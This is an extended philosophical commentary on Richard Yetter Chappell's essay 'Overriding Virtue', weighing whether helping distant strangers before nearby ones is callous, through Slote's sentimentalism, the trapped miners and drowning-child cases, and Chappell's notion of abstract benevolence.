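# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Overriding Virtue": Is It Callous to Help Distant Strangers First?

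## The chapter and the question it asks

*Overriding Virtue* (2019) is a nine-page essay in moral philosophy by Richard Yetter Chappell, who teaches philosophy at the University of Miami. Chappell asks whether a good person could pass over a needy stranger nearby to help needier strangers far away.

The essay is chapter 14 (pages 218–226) of Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer's *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (Oxford University Press, 2019), in which philosophers, economists and political theorists examine the thinking behind a young charitable movement. The book's official description as the first collective study of that thinking is not quite accurate, because William MacAskill (2017), in an introduction also titled *Effective Altruism*, had already presented an issue of the journal *Essays in Philosophy* as the first academic volume wholly about the idea.

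Effective altruism is the project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. Chappell (2023) defines it in almost these words in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*. Seventeen people involved in the new Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name in December 2011, as MacAskill (2019) recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the opening chapter of the Oxford volume. MacAskill defines effective altruism as both a research project and a practical one. Researchers use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and practitioners act on the findings. "Good" here means wellbeing, at least as a working assumption, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

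Donors who follow that last clause tend to give abroad. Pummer and MacAskill's encyclopedia entry, *Effective Altruism* (2019), cites an estimate by GiveWell, which assesses charities, that it costs around $3,500 to prevent one death from malaria by handing out bednets. The United States government typically spends around $9.5 million to save a life. If both figures are accurate, the amount the government spends to save one life would prevent some 2,700 deaths from malaria. Even if the exact ratio is different, a donor in a rich country who gives each life the same weight will seldom find the best use of her money close to home.

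The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes *beneficence*, which covers actions and rules that aim at benefiting others, from *benevolence*, the morally valuable character trait of being disposed to benefit them. Chappell's problem is that the two can seem to conflict. His principle of beneficence is impartial. Where helping others is concerned, we have most reason to help as much as we can, whether those we help are near or far. Yet most people also expect a good person to be sensitive to those around her and to act out of sympathy and empathy. Those feelings respond most readily to people who are nearby or otherwise salient, meaning that they draw our attention whether or not we choose to give it. Michael Slote, Chappell's main opponent, builds his moral theory on this fact. So a person who follows impartial beneficence will sometimes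 have to act against the feelings that seemed to show that she was good. In Chappell's example, she walks past the local soup kitchen or homeless shelter on her way to donate to a more cost-effective charity in the developing world.

A critic can accept every figure in the donor's calculation and still object to what she must be like to make that choice. Evidence about bednets does not answer this objection. Chappell asks whether doing the most good is "in tension with being a *good person*".

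Chappell argues that abstract benevolence is a neglected virtue. He uses the term for a disposition to let impartial moral reasons override or redirect the pull of the most salient need when a greater need lies elsewhere. A person with this disposition need not be callous, because she still feels for those she passes over.

### What the norm leaves room for

A norm of helping as much as one can sounds like utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more wellbeing. Chappell responds to that reaction in his first paragraph. Many people who judge acts by their consequences alone take impartial beneficence to be the whole of morality, but he does not ask his reader to join them. He claims only that, within the domain of beneficence and with all else equal, there is more reason to save many distant people than a few nearby ones.

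The phrase "all else equal" leaves room for moral considerations other than beneficence. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. Someone who believes in rights can hold that beneficence counts in favour of saving the five but that the sixth patient's rights forbid the operation. Or suppose a violinist could relieve more suffering by selling her instrument and taking a job in finance. Chappell leaves open the possibility that morality gives her the leeway to go on playing, however many people need her help. Utilitarians reject both the constraint and the leeway, but one can accept impartial beneficence with or without them. The same is true of special obligations, the duties we owe to particular people, such as our children or those to whom we have made promises. As Chappell states the norm, we should maximise the good only so far as this "violates no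 prior moral duties".

Pummer and MacAskill defend a very similar position, which they call the minimal view. On this view, everyone has a reason to help any other person, whatever that person's race, gender or nationality. The reason gets stronger as the benefit gets larger, so it favours the largest benefit one can provide, unless other things are not equal or something defeats the reason. They describe it as "portable" because it fits within many moral theories that agree on little else. They also define effective altruism as the project of doing the most good *without violating constraints*, and they count the obligation to put friends and family ahead of strangers as one of those constraints.

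Critics have some reason to associate the movement with utilitarianism. MacAskill reports a 2017 survey of the movement in which 52.8 per cent of respondents said that they leaned towards utilitarianism, though the sample was self-selected and he doubts that everyone understood the term. But a norm is not utilitarian just because many of the people who accept it are. A Kantian who thinks that we may never lie, and that we need give away only a modest part of our income, can agree that this part should go where it helps most.

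More precisely, she can agree that there is most *reason* to send the money there. MacAskill shows that it is contested whether sending it elsewhere would be wrong. He imagines someone who has already spent most of her resources altruistically and would now like to give a little to less effective charities that she cares about deeply. Some reasonable views permit this, since she was free not to give the money at all. Chappell does not need to settle the question, because he can defend the donor who gives abroad against a charge of bad character without claiming that the donor who gives at home acts wrongly. He does need the assumption, which he states openly, that beneficence is a significant part of morality, since someone who thought it trivial would have little reason to let it override anything.

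### Mrs Jellyby

In his opening pages, Chappell mentions Mrs Jellyby, from Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* (1852–53). She is a famous emblem of the charge that people who help distant strangers are cold towards those near them. She devotes all her time to a scheme for settling between 150 and 200 families at Borrioboola-Gha, on the left bank of the Niger, to grow coffee and educate the inhabitants. Her own house is filthy. When visitors arrive, one of her children has his head stuck in the railings outside, and another soon falls down a flight of stairs. Her eldest daughter, covered in ink, takes dictation. Mrs Jellyby stays perfectly composed, and one visitor remarks that her eyes seem to see nothing nearer than Africa. Dickens titled the chapter "Telescopic Philanthropy". The Victorian Web, a site on Victorian literature and culture, treats her as a satire on the well-meaning but neglectful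 philanthropist and suggests that the first readers may have had real campaigners in mind, such as Caroline Chisholm.

If impartial beneficence makes Mrs Jellyby a model of virtue, that counts against impartial beneficence. Chappell returns to this objection in his fourth and last section, where he supposes that Mrs Jellyby felt terrible about neglecting her children. Hardly anyone would think this excused her, so her fault cannot be simply that she lacks the right feelings while she does good elsewhere. She owes her children care and does not give it to them. Chappell says she is doing badly as a parent, not as a philanthropist. A donor who chooses between strangers in her own city and strangers abroad has no such duty to either group, so Mrs Jellyby is a poor analogy for her. Advocates of impartial beneficence also do not, in general, tell people to neglect their families.

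Dickens's narrator, Esther Summerson, reaches much the same verdict. She suggests that it is right to begin with the obligations of home, and that no other duties can take their place while they are neglected.

The argument is a good one as far as the children are concerned, but there is more wrong with Mrs Jellyby than her parenting. If the boy who tumbles down the stairs were a neighbour's child, and she smiled sweetly and went on dictating, she would breach no parental duty, but her composure would still make her repellent. Chappell has to deal with that composure separately, by claiming that the virtuous donor still feels for those she passes over.

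Dickens's complaint extends beyond the Jellyby children. Later in the novel Jo, a destitute boy who used to sweep a street crossing, lies dying in London. The narrator observes bitterly that he is not one of Mrs Jellyby's lambs, since he has nothing to do with Borrioboola-Gha; distance and unfamiliarity do not soften him, and he is only "the ordinary home-made article". Jo has no parents in the story, so his case is not one of parental neglect. He is a nearby stranger whom philanthropists focused on Africa overlook. Chappell's donor faces the same choice between near and distant strangers at the door of the homeless shelter. Chappell is entitled to set the Jellyby children aside, but doing so does not answer the complaint about Jo.

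### Fellow citizens and neighbours

Perhaps Londoners owe Jo something they do not owe a child on the Niger. Common-sense morality seems to allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists fellow citizens alongside friends, family, colleagues and people to whom we have made promises. If the list is right, the donor who passes the shelter may be neglecting a duty after all, which would restore the parallel with Mrs Jellyby.

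Chappell doubts that we have special duties to strangers merely because they live in our community or share our citizenship. He does not argue for this, but replies that even if he is wrong, beneficence would be no less impartial. There would be one more special obligation to satisfy before turning to "the demands of beneficence proper". A resident who owes her fellow citizens a certain amount of help would give it first, then allocate the rest of her charitable budget impartially.

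Nearness is a weaker basis for the critic's objection than citizenship is. Someone standing on a river bank has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but so would anyone else in the same spot, and so would a person miles away who could start a rescue machine by pressing a button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that distance matters through its effect on what a person can do, and that nearness in space cannot be the ultimate ground of a special obligation. Distance has little such effect once a bank transfer reaches the Niger as easily as the next street. A critic who claims that we owe more to the people next door will have to point to some relationship with them other than nearness.

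Shared nationality might be such a relationship. In *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots*, the political philosopher David Miller argues that special duties arise within groups that are intrinsically valuable and not inherently unjust, provided that the duties are integral to the relationships within the group. He thinks that nations can meet these conditions, and that we therefore have special duties to our compatriots. But he also holds that we have duties to people everywhere, and that partiality towards compatriots is reasonable only when we balance the two kinds of duty against each other.

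Chappell is sceptical about duties to compatriots, yet his ordering would give them more power than Miller's balancing does, because duties that must be satisfied *before* beneficence begins do not have to compete with distant need. If these duties are limited, so that paying one's taxes or giving some fixed sum to local causes discharges them, conceding them does little harm to Chappell's argument. If they are open-ended, and require us to help any fellow citizen in serious need, then in a country with persistent homelessness nobody would ever finish satisfying them and go on to help the distant poor. Chappell does not say how large the duty might be. He could reply that an open-ended duty to compatriots is implausible, or he could follow Miller and weigh the two kinds of duty against each other, but he would then have to give up the word "before".

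### How much the restriction concedes

Chappell concedes nearly everything to critics of utilitarianism, including rights, promises, a life of their own and the special claims of their children. His remaining claim is about strangers, and it applies only after these have been given their due. This claim is narrower than the word "impartial" suggests, but it still matters because most charitable giving is a choice among strangers.

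Chappell's claim risks being true merely by definition. If every justified preference for people close to us counts as a special obligation, and special obligations by definition lie outside beneficence, then no example could show that beneficence is partial. I think the claim still has substance because it rules some things out.

A critic who wants an exception for the people near her has to name a relationship that justifies it, and being able to see them is not one. MacAskill excludes from effective altruism the view that the wellbeing of one's co-nationals counts for more than that of foreigners, and Chappell's norm excludes it too. Chappell disagrees outright with a person who holds this view, because she wants to give her co-nationals extra weight in all her giving, rather than fulfill a prior duty to them and then be impartial with what is left.

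The restriction concedes almost nothing to the critic who finds the donor cold, and it does not answer him either, since he never said that the donor owed the man outside the shelter a special duty. Chappell accepts as much when he grants that it might be callous to feel unmoved by the needs of salient others, even after meeting every special obligation. The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more radical complaint in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*. She objects to the abstract standpoint itself, which in her view leaves no room for an ethics of virtue in which acting rightly depends on an engaged response to one's circumstances. Exempting children and compatriots from the calculation would not satisfy her, since the donor would still take up that standpoint towards everyone else.

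## The case for putting nearby need first, and Chappell's reply

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that we are just as obligated to save a distant child by giving to famine relief as we are to save a child drowning in front of us. He thought that distance, the most obvious difference between the two cases, could not matter by itself. Most people who encounter this argument still believe that leaving the drowning child is worse. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy*, Slote (2007) argues that they are right, though he thinks empathy is a better explanation than distance.

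Slote uses "empathy" to mean feeling another person's pain and "sympathy" to mean feeling sorry that she is in pain. A danger we can see engages our empathy more forcefully than one we know only by description. Singer could accept all of this as psychology. But Slote is a sentimentalist, someone who grounds morality in feelings, and he proposes that an act is wrong if and only if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Watching the child drown shows a much greater lack of that concern than throwing away a charity's letter.

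Slote's view does not depend on physical nearness. Frances Kamm, who thinks distance does matter morally, imagines a woman who can see overseas and sees a stranger suffering there. Kamm thinks the woman is permitted to turn off her long-distance vision and pay the stranger no special attention. Slote finds it inhumane to turn away from the person she sees and coldly send the help to someone she merely knows about. Pointing out that a bank transfer reaches the Niger as easily as the next street therefore does not answer him.

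Slote thinks that by adolescence children can empathise with whole groups of people they have never met, and that parents and schools can strengthen this capacity with novels, films and foreign exchanges. In his view, someone with fully developed empathy would give a good deal to strangers abroad, probably more than most of us give now, though much less than Singer asks. But Slote (2010) says in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* that when we cannot help everyone, it is wrong, other things being equal, to save someone whose trouble we merely know about over someone whose trouble we perceive. On his theory, if Chappell's donor sees a man shivering outside the homeless shelter and walks on, her coldness makes the act wrong.

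### The trapped miners

In Slote's best-known example, a cave-in has trapped some miners, and rescuing them would use up the money for safety devices that would save more miners in later accidents. Most of us would still want to rescue the trapped miners, even if the person deciding is far away and has never seen them or the future victims. Slote attributes this to a second kind of immediacy, that of time. The trapped miners are in "clear and present danger", while the others are not yet in danger.

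The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that society should install the devices and even be willing to tell the trapped miners so to their faces. Slote thinks anyone who chose this way would lack compassion, however many lives she meant to save.

Slote qualifies the claim in a note, allowing that if the devices would save ten times as many miners as the rescue, choosing the devices need not show any lack of compassion. Cottingham (2010), in *Empathy and Ethics*, thinks this concession undermines Slote's position. He argues that once the numbers are large enough, a calculation of lives saved has overridden any feeling for the men underground, and Slote's theory begins to look like consequentialism. Slote replies that many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save five also think it right to kill one to save some vast number, and nobody calls them consequentialists. This is a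 fair reply to the charge of consequentialism, but it doesn't explain how empathy, which responds so weakly to people known only by description, could be sensitive to whether there are a hundred of them or fifteen.

The qualification also helps Chappell's donor. The ratio of 2,700 to one between bednets and American government spending does not apply to a soup kitchen, which has different costs and mostly does not save lives. But if the donor's money would do even ten times as much good abroad, Slote may not object to her compassion. He disagrees with Chappell most sharply when the distant need is only modestly greater.

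### If empathy had tracked race

Chappell's first reply to Slote concerns what human empathy might have been like. In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human empathy could have responded more strongly to people of one's own race, even when fully developed.
2. If it had, sentimentalism would have approved of favouring one's own race.
3. Favouring one's own race would still have been wrong.
4. So sentimentalism would have been false, and some other moral theory would have been true.
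5. That other theory would have explained what is wrong with racial favouritism without relying on empathy.
6. Nothing prevents that theory from being true in the actual world too, so we do not need sentimentalism.

Chappell's last step is to ask what stops the other theory from being correct here as well. The step follows if basic moral principles are the same in every possible situation, as philosophers usually assume. Someone could reject that assumption and keep sentimentalism for creatures with our psychology, but they would then need two unrelated explanations of why racial favouritism is wrong, one for us and one for people whose empathy had developed differently.

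In 2007 Slote answered mostly with evidence. The psychologist Martin Hoffman had found "surprisingly little evidence" of a natural racial bias in empathy, and children who do show one may have learned it from adults or may grow out of it. This does not refute the argument, since step 1 requires only that the bias be possible. Chappell quotes Slote's admission that the ethics of empathy may be "hostage to future biological and psychological research". Slote was discussing bias between the sexes there, however, and was more confident about race. In a note, Slote mentions Jorge Garcia's suggestion that preferring one's own race may be unobjectionable when it involves no hatred of other races or indifference to them. If Garcia were right, step 3 would be in doubt. But Slote says only that Garcia might be right, and readers who are more confident that racial favouritism is wrong than that sentimentalism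 is right will not want to defend the theory this way.

Slote has a better defence, which relies on the words "fully developed". In a 2010 reply to critics, he argues that more empathy would correct biased empathy, and that fully empathic concern may be a fixed standard that actual people and societies only approximate. Racially biased empathy would then not be fully developed, and step 1 would be false.

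Whether this works depends on what full development is. The 2007 book describes it as what human empathy would become in favourable circumstances. But that is a matter of fact, and empathy could have turned out to be racially biased even in those circumstances. Slote could instead define fully developed empathy as empathy without the objectionable biases, but then he would need some way other than empathy to identify which biases are objectionable. He also has to explain why a moral education that rids us of a preference for our own race would leave us with a preference for people we can see. Hoffman, on whose research Slote relies throughout, believes that no amount of training would remove empathy's bias towards those near and dear to us, and concludes that morality needs something besides empathy.

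Chappell says in a footnote that Slote has since told him he no longer considers sentimentalism contingent in this way. Slote's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) suggests how he could defend this position. Kauppinen (2017), in *Empathy as the Moral Sense?*, traces the idea to Saul Kripke's work on how words get their reference. We pick out heat by a sensation it causes in us, but heat itself is the motion of molecules, and a fire would be just as hot if no one could feel it. Slote claims that we similarly pick out moral goodness by the warmth we feel, through empathy, towards a warm-hearted person. He argues that only warm-heartedness can cause that feeling, so moral goodness is necessarily warm-heartedness. If this is correct, people with racially biased empathy might approve of racial favouritism, but their approval would not make it right, so Step 2 would fail.

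This is Slote's strongest answer, but it protects him only if our own empathy is free of racial bias. If psychologists discovered that fully developed empathy in actual human beings does favour one's own race, Slote would have to conclude that racial favouritism is acceptable, because his account ties the meaning of "right" to the empathy we actually have. Most people would conclude instead that his account was mistaken. Chappell can therefore restate his argument using a possible discovery about us instead of a possible world. Kauppinen objects more generally that it makes sense to wonder whether someone whose motives win our approval is really good. If Slote were right about what "good" means, anyone who wondered this would be confused about the word.

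### Behind the veil

Even if Chappell has refuted sentimentalism, it does not follow that we should let the miners die. Frazer and Slote, in *Sentimentalist Virtue Ethics*, describe Slote as the only present-day proponent of the theory's virtue-ethical form, but many people would rescue the miners, and some may have other reasons for doing so. Chappell therefore needs an argument about the miners themselves. He uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment associated with John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which we ask what self-interested people would choose if they did not know who they were or when they lived.

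In an invented example, ten miners are trapped, the devices would save 15 future miners, and each option saves everyone in one group and no one in the other. Behind the veil, you are equally likely to be any of the 25. Your chance of survival is 10 in 25 (40 per cent) if the policy is rescue and 15 in 25 (60 per cent) if the policy is to buy the devices, so a prudent person chooses the devices.

Chappell offers the veil as a way to reach a fair and unbiased verdict. But he and Slote disagree about whether responding more strongly to present danger is a bias, and a chooser who does not know which miners are trapped now cannot give their present danger any weight. Slote can agree that this chooser would pick the devices and deny that anything follows about people who do know. As an objection to Slote, the veil expresses the impartiality that Chappell already accepts and gives Slote no new reason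 to accept it.

The argument is stronger if the ignorance is real. Suppose a mining company asks its new recruits, before any accident, how it should spend its money after a cave-in, and the recruits face the two risks in the proportions above. Each recruit has a selfish reason to vote for the devices, without having to pretend ignorance. Slote could still hold that compassion requires a rescue once the roof has fallen, but he would be recommending, out of compassion for the miners, a policy that gives each of them a worse chance of living. This version does not cover miners not yet born or hired, so for them Chappell still needs the imaginary veil.

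If there were 100 future miners instead of 15, the chances would be about 9 per cent and 91 per cent. Slote's concession about numbers would then permit choosing the devices, so the disagreement is about cases like the first one.

Chappell also accuses Slote of a kind of "moral fetishism", of caring more about sentiments than about lives. This is unfair, because Slote uses empathy to decide whose lives to save first. He does not weigh the rescuer's feelings against the future miners' lives. Cottingham objects more accurately that explaining our responses by pointing to empathy does not justify them.

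### The child in front of you

The miners are a fairly easy case for Chappell, since nobody has to watch them die. His 2016 blog post *Opposite Day* contains a much harder one. The post is the text of a speech he gave in a debate at St Andrews, defending the motion "Charity begins at home". He was not comfortable with the motion, so he attributes the speech to his "evil twin", Ricardo, and invites readers to find the mistakes.

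Ricardo supposes that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for about £2,000, and that you have withdrawn £4,000 to save two. On your way to the post office, you pass a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. Nobody else is there, and jumping in will ruin the money. Ricardo says you must obviously jump in. If your neighbour watched the child drown because he wanted to save two other children, you would think him callous, or robotic, and "more moved by math than by sympathy". Ricardo concludes from this that we must support those in need in our local community.

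Chappell discusses this case in his comments under the blog post, not in "Overriding Virtue" itself. When a reader pointed out that you could take the money out of your pocket first, Chappell answered that the intuition would remain even if a fire imp guarded the pond and demanded £4,000 to burn. He preferred two other replies.

The intuition may support putting visible needs first, but most local needs are as invisible to us as needs abroad. It therefore gives us no reason to prefer an unseen charity across town to one across the world. This refutes Ricardo's conclusion about local communities. It also defends a donor who walks past the shelter and sees only a building, but not one who sees the man outside. It also doesn't resolve the case of the child in the pond, whose need is visible.

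Chappell's other reply is that the intuition is corrupt. The child's need is more salient to us but no more important, and we should try to act as we would if we saw the distant children just as vividly. He compares a case in which ten children are drowning in another pond just beyond the first. He thinks we should leave the one child to save the ten. Slote can accept this verdict, since all the children are nearby and in present danger, but he will reject the claim that we should treat people we cannot see as though we could see them.

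A reader called Angra proposed a harder case for Slote. Bob sees a child drowning, but unless he reaches a switch 500 metres away in time, a bomb will kill two children 1,000 kilometres away. It seems to Angra that Bob has no obligation to save the child he can see. If so, two unseen children can outweigh one seen child, and the difference need not be tenfold. Speaking for Ricardo, Chappell suggested that the switch makes Bob "causally proximate" to the distant children, though he doubted that this was a principled distinction. Angra replied that online banking makes a donor just as causally close to one charity as to another.

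Chappell had discussed a similar case four years earlier, in the comments under his 2012 blog post *Singer's Pond and Quality of Will*. A reader described a man who leaves a drowning child in order to catch a flight to a job interview, having resolved to give away much of his higher salary. Chappell found it hard to have clear intuitions about such a contrived story, but he was inclined to call the man "pretty clearly blameless", like someone who passes one drowning child to reach a pond where five are drowning.

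*Virtue and Salience* (Chappell and Yetter-Chappell 2016) helps explain why such a man seems monstrous. It distinguishes between which act is most worth choosing and what an act reveals about the person who does it. A need that grabs our attention activates whatever concern for others we have. The paper cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants were much less willing to give what they took to be electric shocks when they had to hold the victim's hand on the plate than when they could only hear him. So a person who does nothing for a child drowning before his eyes must care very little about other people, while someone who ignores a charity appeal may care a fair amount without the appeal activating that concern. The two failures can be equally wrong even though the first reveals a much worse character.

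Their argument concerns people who do nothing, but the man with £4,000 is on his way to save two lives. Either he feels little for the child in the pond, or he feels a great deal and cares about the distant children even more. Few people care that much about distant children, so an onlooker will reasonably suspect that he feels little for the child in the pond. That suspicion would explain our horror without showing that he chose wrongly, and our horror would be misplaced in the rare case where the suspicion is false.

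The definition of abstract benevolence seems to have the same implication, since it puts the greater need ahead of the most salient one. No need is more salient than the drowning child's, but two deaths are worse than one. Unless some other duty intervenes, the virtuous person lets the child drown, however terrible she feels about it. Chappell does allow prior duties to limit beneficence, so he could add a duty to rescue people in immediate danger in front of us. But he denies that salient people are more deserving of aid, so he would then have to explain why being in front of us matters. He cannot appeal to urgency either, because he told another reader in 2012 that a need is not more important just because it must be met sooner.

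In a note to his passage on the miners, Chappell refers readers to the next chapter of the volume, Mogensen's *The callousness objection* (2019), which discusses the pond case directly. Mogensen thinks there would be something morally horrendous about letting the child drown, even to save more people through donations. He also wants to keep Singer's claim that our obligations to donate are as strong as our obligation to save the child. These views look inconsistent, because if each distant life generates an equally strong obligation, two such lives ought to outweigh one. To hold both, one has to deny that the strength of an obligation, measured by how much we must sacrifice to fulfil it, settles which obligation takes priority when we cannot fulfil them all. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he is attracted to theories on which moral reasons have several independent sources and doing good is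 only one of them. Such theories leave room for this denial, but he then has to explain why the child in the pond takes priority. Chappell avoids having to explain this by accepting that a good person could walk past the child to the post office.

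## Abstract benevolence: overriding sympathy without losing it

If a good person can walk past a drowning child to the post office, she must have some good quality that an onlooker would miss. Chappell looks for it in benevolence, or generalised well-wishing. A benevolent person wants things to go as well as possible for people and other sentient beings, whoever and wherever they are. People with this wish tend to do good, but Chappell thinks it is also fitting in itself, because it directs a person towards what is actually good. Throughout his argument, he judges a trait mainly by whether it fits the values at stake.

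### Moved by statistics

A critic who finds the donor cold will not be reassured to hear that she wishes everybody well, so Chappell turns to a passage in Bertrand Russell's *On Education* (1926). Russell begins with the small child who cries because a brother or sister is crying. Sympathy can then extend to people we have no special affection for, and to suffering that we know about but cannot see or hear. Russell thinks this second extension depends largely on intelligence. Some people get only as far as being touched by a good novel, while others can "be moved emotionally by statistics". He calls this capacity abstract sympathy and says it is as rare as it is important.

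Someone with abstract sympathy could read a table of malaria deaths and grieve. If she saved more people far away instead of helping a few nearby, her choice might show more feeling for others than ordinary sympathy does. So putting greater distant needs first is not necessarily callous. Chappell then imagines an ideally virtuous agent, who feels distant needs as strongly as nearby ones. For her, saving the larger group far away would be like saving the larger of two nearby groups, which nobody thinks callous.

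Slote would deny that human empathy could ever develop this far, but Chappell needs only the claim that we would admire such a person if she existed. The bigger problem is that few donors resemble her. Most people who give abroad do so because they read an evaluation and found it convincing, and they still feel most warmly toward whoever is in front of them. Chappell admits that we are not ideally virtuous, and asks how we should judge such donors. They do what the ideal agent would do, and for good reasons. But they also let harm come to the people they see most vividly, for the sake of a good that they don't fully grasp emotionally.

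Chappell's answer is abstract benevolence, which lets such donors act on the greater need even when their natural sympathy favours someone nearby. Unlike abstract sympathy, which is a feeling, abstract benevolence is a disposition to act on reasons whether or not one has the feeling. It corrects for the bias in ordinary sympathy, much as someone who knows his watch runs five minutes fast subtracts five minutes. Chappell calls it a virtue "specific to imperfect agents like ourselves", since an ideal agent's sympathy would have no such bias to correct.

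This distinction means that Chappell cannot simply borrow Russell's defence. Russell's reader of statistics is not callous, because she feels so much for people far away. A donor with abstract benevolence may feel very little for them, and even the robotic neighbour in the pond story could have the trait. If the donor is warm, her warmth must lie in her feelings for the people she passes. The definition leaves this open, since it allows her either to override her sympathy or to redirect it.

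### Past the soup kitchen

The donor who passes the soup kitchen on her way to give abroad sends her money to the same place whether she overrides her sympathy or redirects it. If she overrides it, she feels its full force and gives abroad anyway, through strength of will. If she redirects it, all her sympathy goes to the people overseas and she feels no pull towards the kitchen.

Redirecting is more comfortable, but Chappell thinks comfort is "the wrong sort of reason" for calling a trait a virtue. He is asking which feelings are appropriate, and an appropriate feeling may be unpleasant. He does not consider a less selfish version of the argument from comfort, which is that a donor who feels wretched every time she passes the kitchen may stop giving after a year, and people abroad would then lose her help. Chappell could reply that this gives her a reason to want to feel less torn, or to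 avoid the kitchen, but doesn't show that her feeling is a mistake.

Chappell sees no good reason to think that a virtuous person's feelings never conflict, though some philosophers may infer this from the unity of the virtues. If virtues orient us towards goods, and goods can conflict, then virtuous motives can conflict too. Even a single virtue can produce conflicting motives, as when a generous person has one free afternoon and two friends who need help moving house. In a note, Chappell prefers a more modest version of the unity doctrine, on which nobody can fully have one virtue without the practical intelligence that brings the others with it. On this version, someone with all the virtues could still face painful choices.

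### Banknotes and people

Chappell begins his case for overriding with a choice between two £20 notes. It would be bizarre to feel torn between them, because banknotes are fungible. They matter only for what they can buy, and either note will buy the same things. If you can save only one of two innocent people, the reasons on each side are also equally strong, but you should feel ambivalent rather than indifferent, because you should want each of them to live.

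Chappell had already developed this contrast in *Value Receptacles* (2015), where he defends utilitarianism against critics such as John Rawls, who complain that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons and treat us as interchangeable containers for happiness. He imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has two poisoned people pleading in front of her and enough anti-venom for one. Total welfare will be the same whomever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, but he does not think utilitarians have to make it. Connie's only basic desire is for aggregate welfare, and she values each person merely as a contribution to the total. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each person's welfare, with a strength in proportion to the good at stake.

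Suppose the donor's money would do 10 units of good at the soup kitchen and 100 abroad. Both utilitarians would send it abroad. Connie would have nothing to regret, just as an investor has nothing to regret in paying $5 to receive $10. The better utilitarian would still want the people at the kitchen to eat, and helping someone else does not satisfy that desire. In Chappell's phrase, the lesser interest is "merely outweighed, not cancelled", and it leaves a "moral remainder", something to regret even after the right choice. A donor who felt no regret would arguably show too little respect for the people she passed, however well she spent her money.

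This is a good argument against redirecting sympathy *wholly*, since that would treat the people at the kitchen as replaceable. It doesn't show that the donor's sympathy should keep its full force. According to *Value Receptacles*, the strength of a desire should be proportional to the value of its object. If so, the donor should care ten times as much about what her money could do abroad as about what it could do at the kitchen. Being human, she may instead care three times as much about the kitchen. Some of her sympathy for the people there is fitting, but the excess is the bias that abstract benevolence is meant to correct. Ideally she would redirect part of her sympathy and keep the rest. Chappell leaves out this possibility when he offers a choice between overriding sympathy and redirecting it wholeheartedly.

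Chappell partly anticipates this in a note. He says that overriding a salient need will feel harder than choosing between two global charities, even when the losses are equally regrettable, because creatures with limited minds cannot regret everything regrettable. The donor can therefore infer from her pang that someone has lost out, but she cannot reliably judge from it how much they have lost.

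The donor's choice also differs from Connie's. Connie can see both of the people who need her, but the donor has never heard of the people her money will help, so she cannot have a separate desire for each of them. *Value Receptacles* allows her a generic desire for the welfare of unknown people, as a placeholder for the particular desires she would form if she knew them. Chappell finds nothing disrespectful in this, since people she has never heard of can hardly be anything but faceless to her. That seems right, but having only a placeholder desire for them helps explain why she may need strength of will to put them ahead of a man she can see.

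### Lazar's kangaroos

In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* (2019), Seth Lazar thinks *Value Receptacles* misunderstands the complaint about separateness. He first objects that Connie's outlook makes no sense, because aggregate welfare just is the welfare of all the individuals together. She therefore cannot value the total for its own sake without also valuing each individual's welfare for its own sake.

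Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, replies that people have this sort of desire all the time. Someone offered a massage of either her left foot or her right, each equally pleasant, will not feel torn, because she wants that kind of pleasure and either massage would provide it. Connie's attitude is therefore coherent, but she is wrong to have the attitude towards people that she could rightly have towards massages. This reply succeeds because we can tell the two attitudes apart by how a person feels when she has to choose.

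Lazar's other main objection is that separateness concerns what we may do to people, not our attitudes. He imagines a nature reserve manager who has to cull some kangaroos so that the others do not starve. He thinks the cull is defensible, because kangaroos lack the moral status of human beings and we may trade their lives off against each other. Yet he says it would be "extraordinarily callous" to feel no ambivalence about it. If ambivalence is appropriate even here, it cannot be what distinguishes respect for separate persons.

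Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, draws the opposite conclusion. A manager who regrets each death already treats the kangaroos as mattering individually. If critics use "separateness" to mean only that we may not sacrifice one person for others, they have restated their opposition to utilitarianism without giving a reason for it. Lazar also points out that losses and gains within a single life need not cancel out, and Chappell partly agrees. He thinks a person with one painkiller should be indifferent between relieving today's headache and an identical one tomorrow, but that someone who gives up life as a struggling artist to become a human rights lawyer may reasonably regret the life she did not choose.

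"Overriding Virtue" hardly depends on who wins this argument. The chapter leaves room for rights against being sacrificed, so Lazar could keep those rights and still accept what Chappell says about the donor. Lazar's own example even supports Chappell, since the manager does the right thing but would still be callous if she felt nothing.

Lazar raises a further objection that Chappell's two replies do not address. He says that someone who values Geraint's well-being for its own sake may still not value *Geraint*, because Geraint matters to her only when his well-being is at stake. Chappell could point out that he wants us to care about Geraint's well-being for Geraint's sake. Lazar would say this is not enough, because a person who matters unconditionally can affect what we ought to do in ways that do not depend on his well-being. Lazar admits that this presupposes his own account of moral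 status, which utilitarians reject.

### Virtue or self-control?

Aristotle distinguished the temperate person, who declines a third helping because she does not want it, from the self-controlled person, who wants it and resists. Both act well, but he thought the temperate person was better. Schroeder (2016) explains in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics* that Aristotle applied this ranking only to bodily pleasures, and that modern virtue ethicists have extended it to courage, honesty and charity. Philippa Foot, for example, held that someone who helps others easily shows more charity than someone who finds it hard, because the sympathy that makes helping easier is part of the virtue.

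Chappell's donor does badly by this standard, because her sympathy for people nearby makes it hard for her to help people abroad. Chappell describes overriding as "buttressing one's motivational strength of will", which sounds very much like self-control.

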